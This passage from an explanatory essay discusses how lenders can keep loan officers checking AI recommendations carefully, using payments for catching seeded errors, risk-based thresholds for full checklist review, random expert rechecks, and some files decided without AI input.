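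In a simplified version of the model that Yin and colleagues use, the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile for a loan officer rises as AI errors become rarer. Suppose that catching every AI error would take effort worth $5 a file to the officer, while catching half would take only $1.25 because the easiest checks come first. At that halfway point, catching one more percentage point of the errors takes about 5 cents of effort per file. The lender pays a bonus for each correct decision. If the AI is wrong on 20% of files, the extra point makes the officer right on 0.2% more of them, so a $25 bonus covers the 5 cents. If the AI is wrong on 1% of files, the bonus has to be $500.

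Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as errors become rarer, though some rules may need smaller increases. Random spot checks of ordinary files don't help, because the AI was right in most of those files too.

Their solution is to pay officers for correcting seeded errors. If 5% of files have a seed and the officer earns $100 for each one corrected, the extra percentage point is again worth 5 cents a file, however accurate the AI is. An officer who catches half of the seeds earns an average of $2.50 a file. The lender also has to pay to create the seeds.

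The scheme is promising but unproven with real reviewers, because the researchers assumed how people would respond to the payments. The model also leaves out false alarms. An officer with $100 at stake might object to anything doubtful. The lender should therefore pay only when the officer names the defect, and deduct money for objections to files that experts have confirmed as sound. Paying officers for loans that perform is riskier, as Chan's participants showed when they avoided the AI's explanations.

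*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that bonuses adjusted to the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI. The bonuses also increased mental effort, reduced the number of people who completed the tasks, and sometimes made people rely less on an AI that was clearly better than they were.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, organisations may respond to the paradox by delaying better AI, accepting occasional failures or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A more attractive option is AI with predictable weak spots, so people can concentrate on them. For a lender, that means deciding in advance which files should get the full checklist.

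### Which files to check, and which items to drop

The trial's results can set the threshold. With the costs above, and assuming that a missed defect costs 20 hours of staff time, the checklist pays for itself on any type of file where more than about 1.7% of recommendations are defective. If a missed defect costs 200 hours, as it might for a large loan, the threshold falls below 0.2%. The lender could then apply rules like these:

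| Files | Review |
|---|---|
| Large loans, and coverage within 0.05 of the floor | Full checklist |
| The first 300 recommendations after a change to the model, its instructions or the policy | Full checklist |
| Types of file with a defect rate above the threshold | Full checklist |
| All other files | Ordinary reading, with experts rechecking a random sample |
| A small random share of all files | Officer decides before seeing any AI output |

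Experts should recheck the sampled files against the original documents, because officers with the checklist still miss 40% of the defects. If the experts find no defects in 300 randomly chosen files, the lender can be about 95% confident that the true defect rate is below 1%. If they find even one serious defect, the lender has reason to return that type of file to full review until it understands the cause.

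Deciding some files without AI helps officers maintain their skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people as learning mainly by diagnosing the AI's failures, so they need more practice on their own as failures become rarer. The model implies that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive AI input to keep their skill. No lender would accept that share, and the figure depends heavily on assumed rates of learning and forgetting, but the model still gives lenders a reason to have officers decide some files without AI.

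To decide whether to drop an item, the lender should compare how often officers catch the errors seeded to test it when they have the item and when they don't. An item that no real file has failed for a year may still be worth keeping if officers catch many more of these errors with it. If they catch no more, the item only takes up time and should go, however important its subject. It should also go if its false alarms cost the lender more than the defects it finds would have. The lender should combine results from several rounds of testing before removing anything, because 200 seeded reviews divided among five types of error leave only 40 for each. With numbers that small, even a rise in detection from 40% to 60% could be chance.
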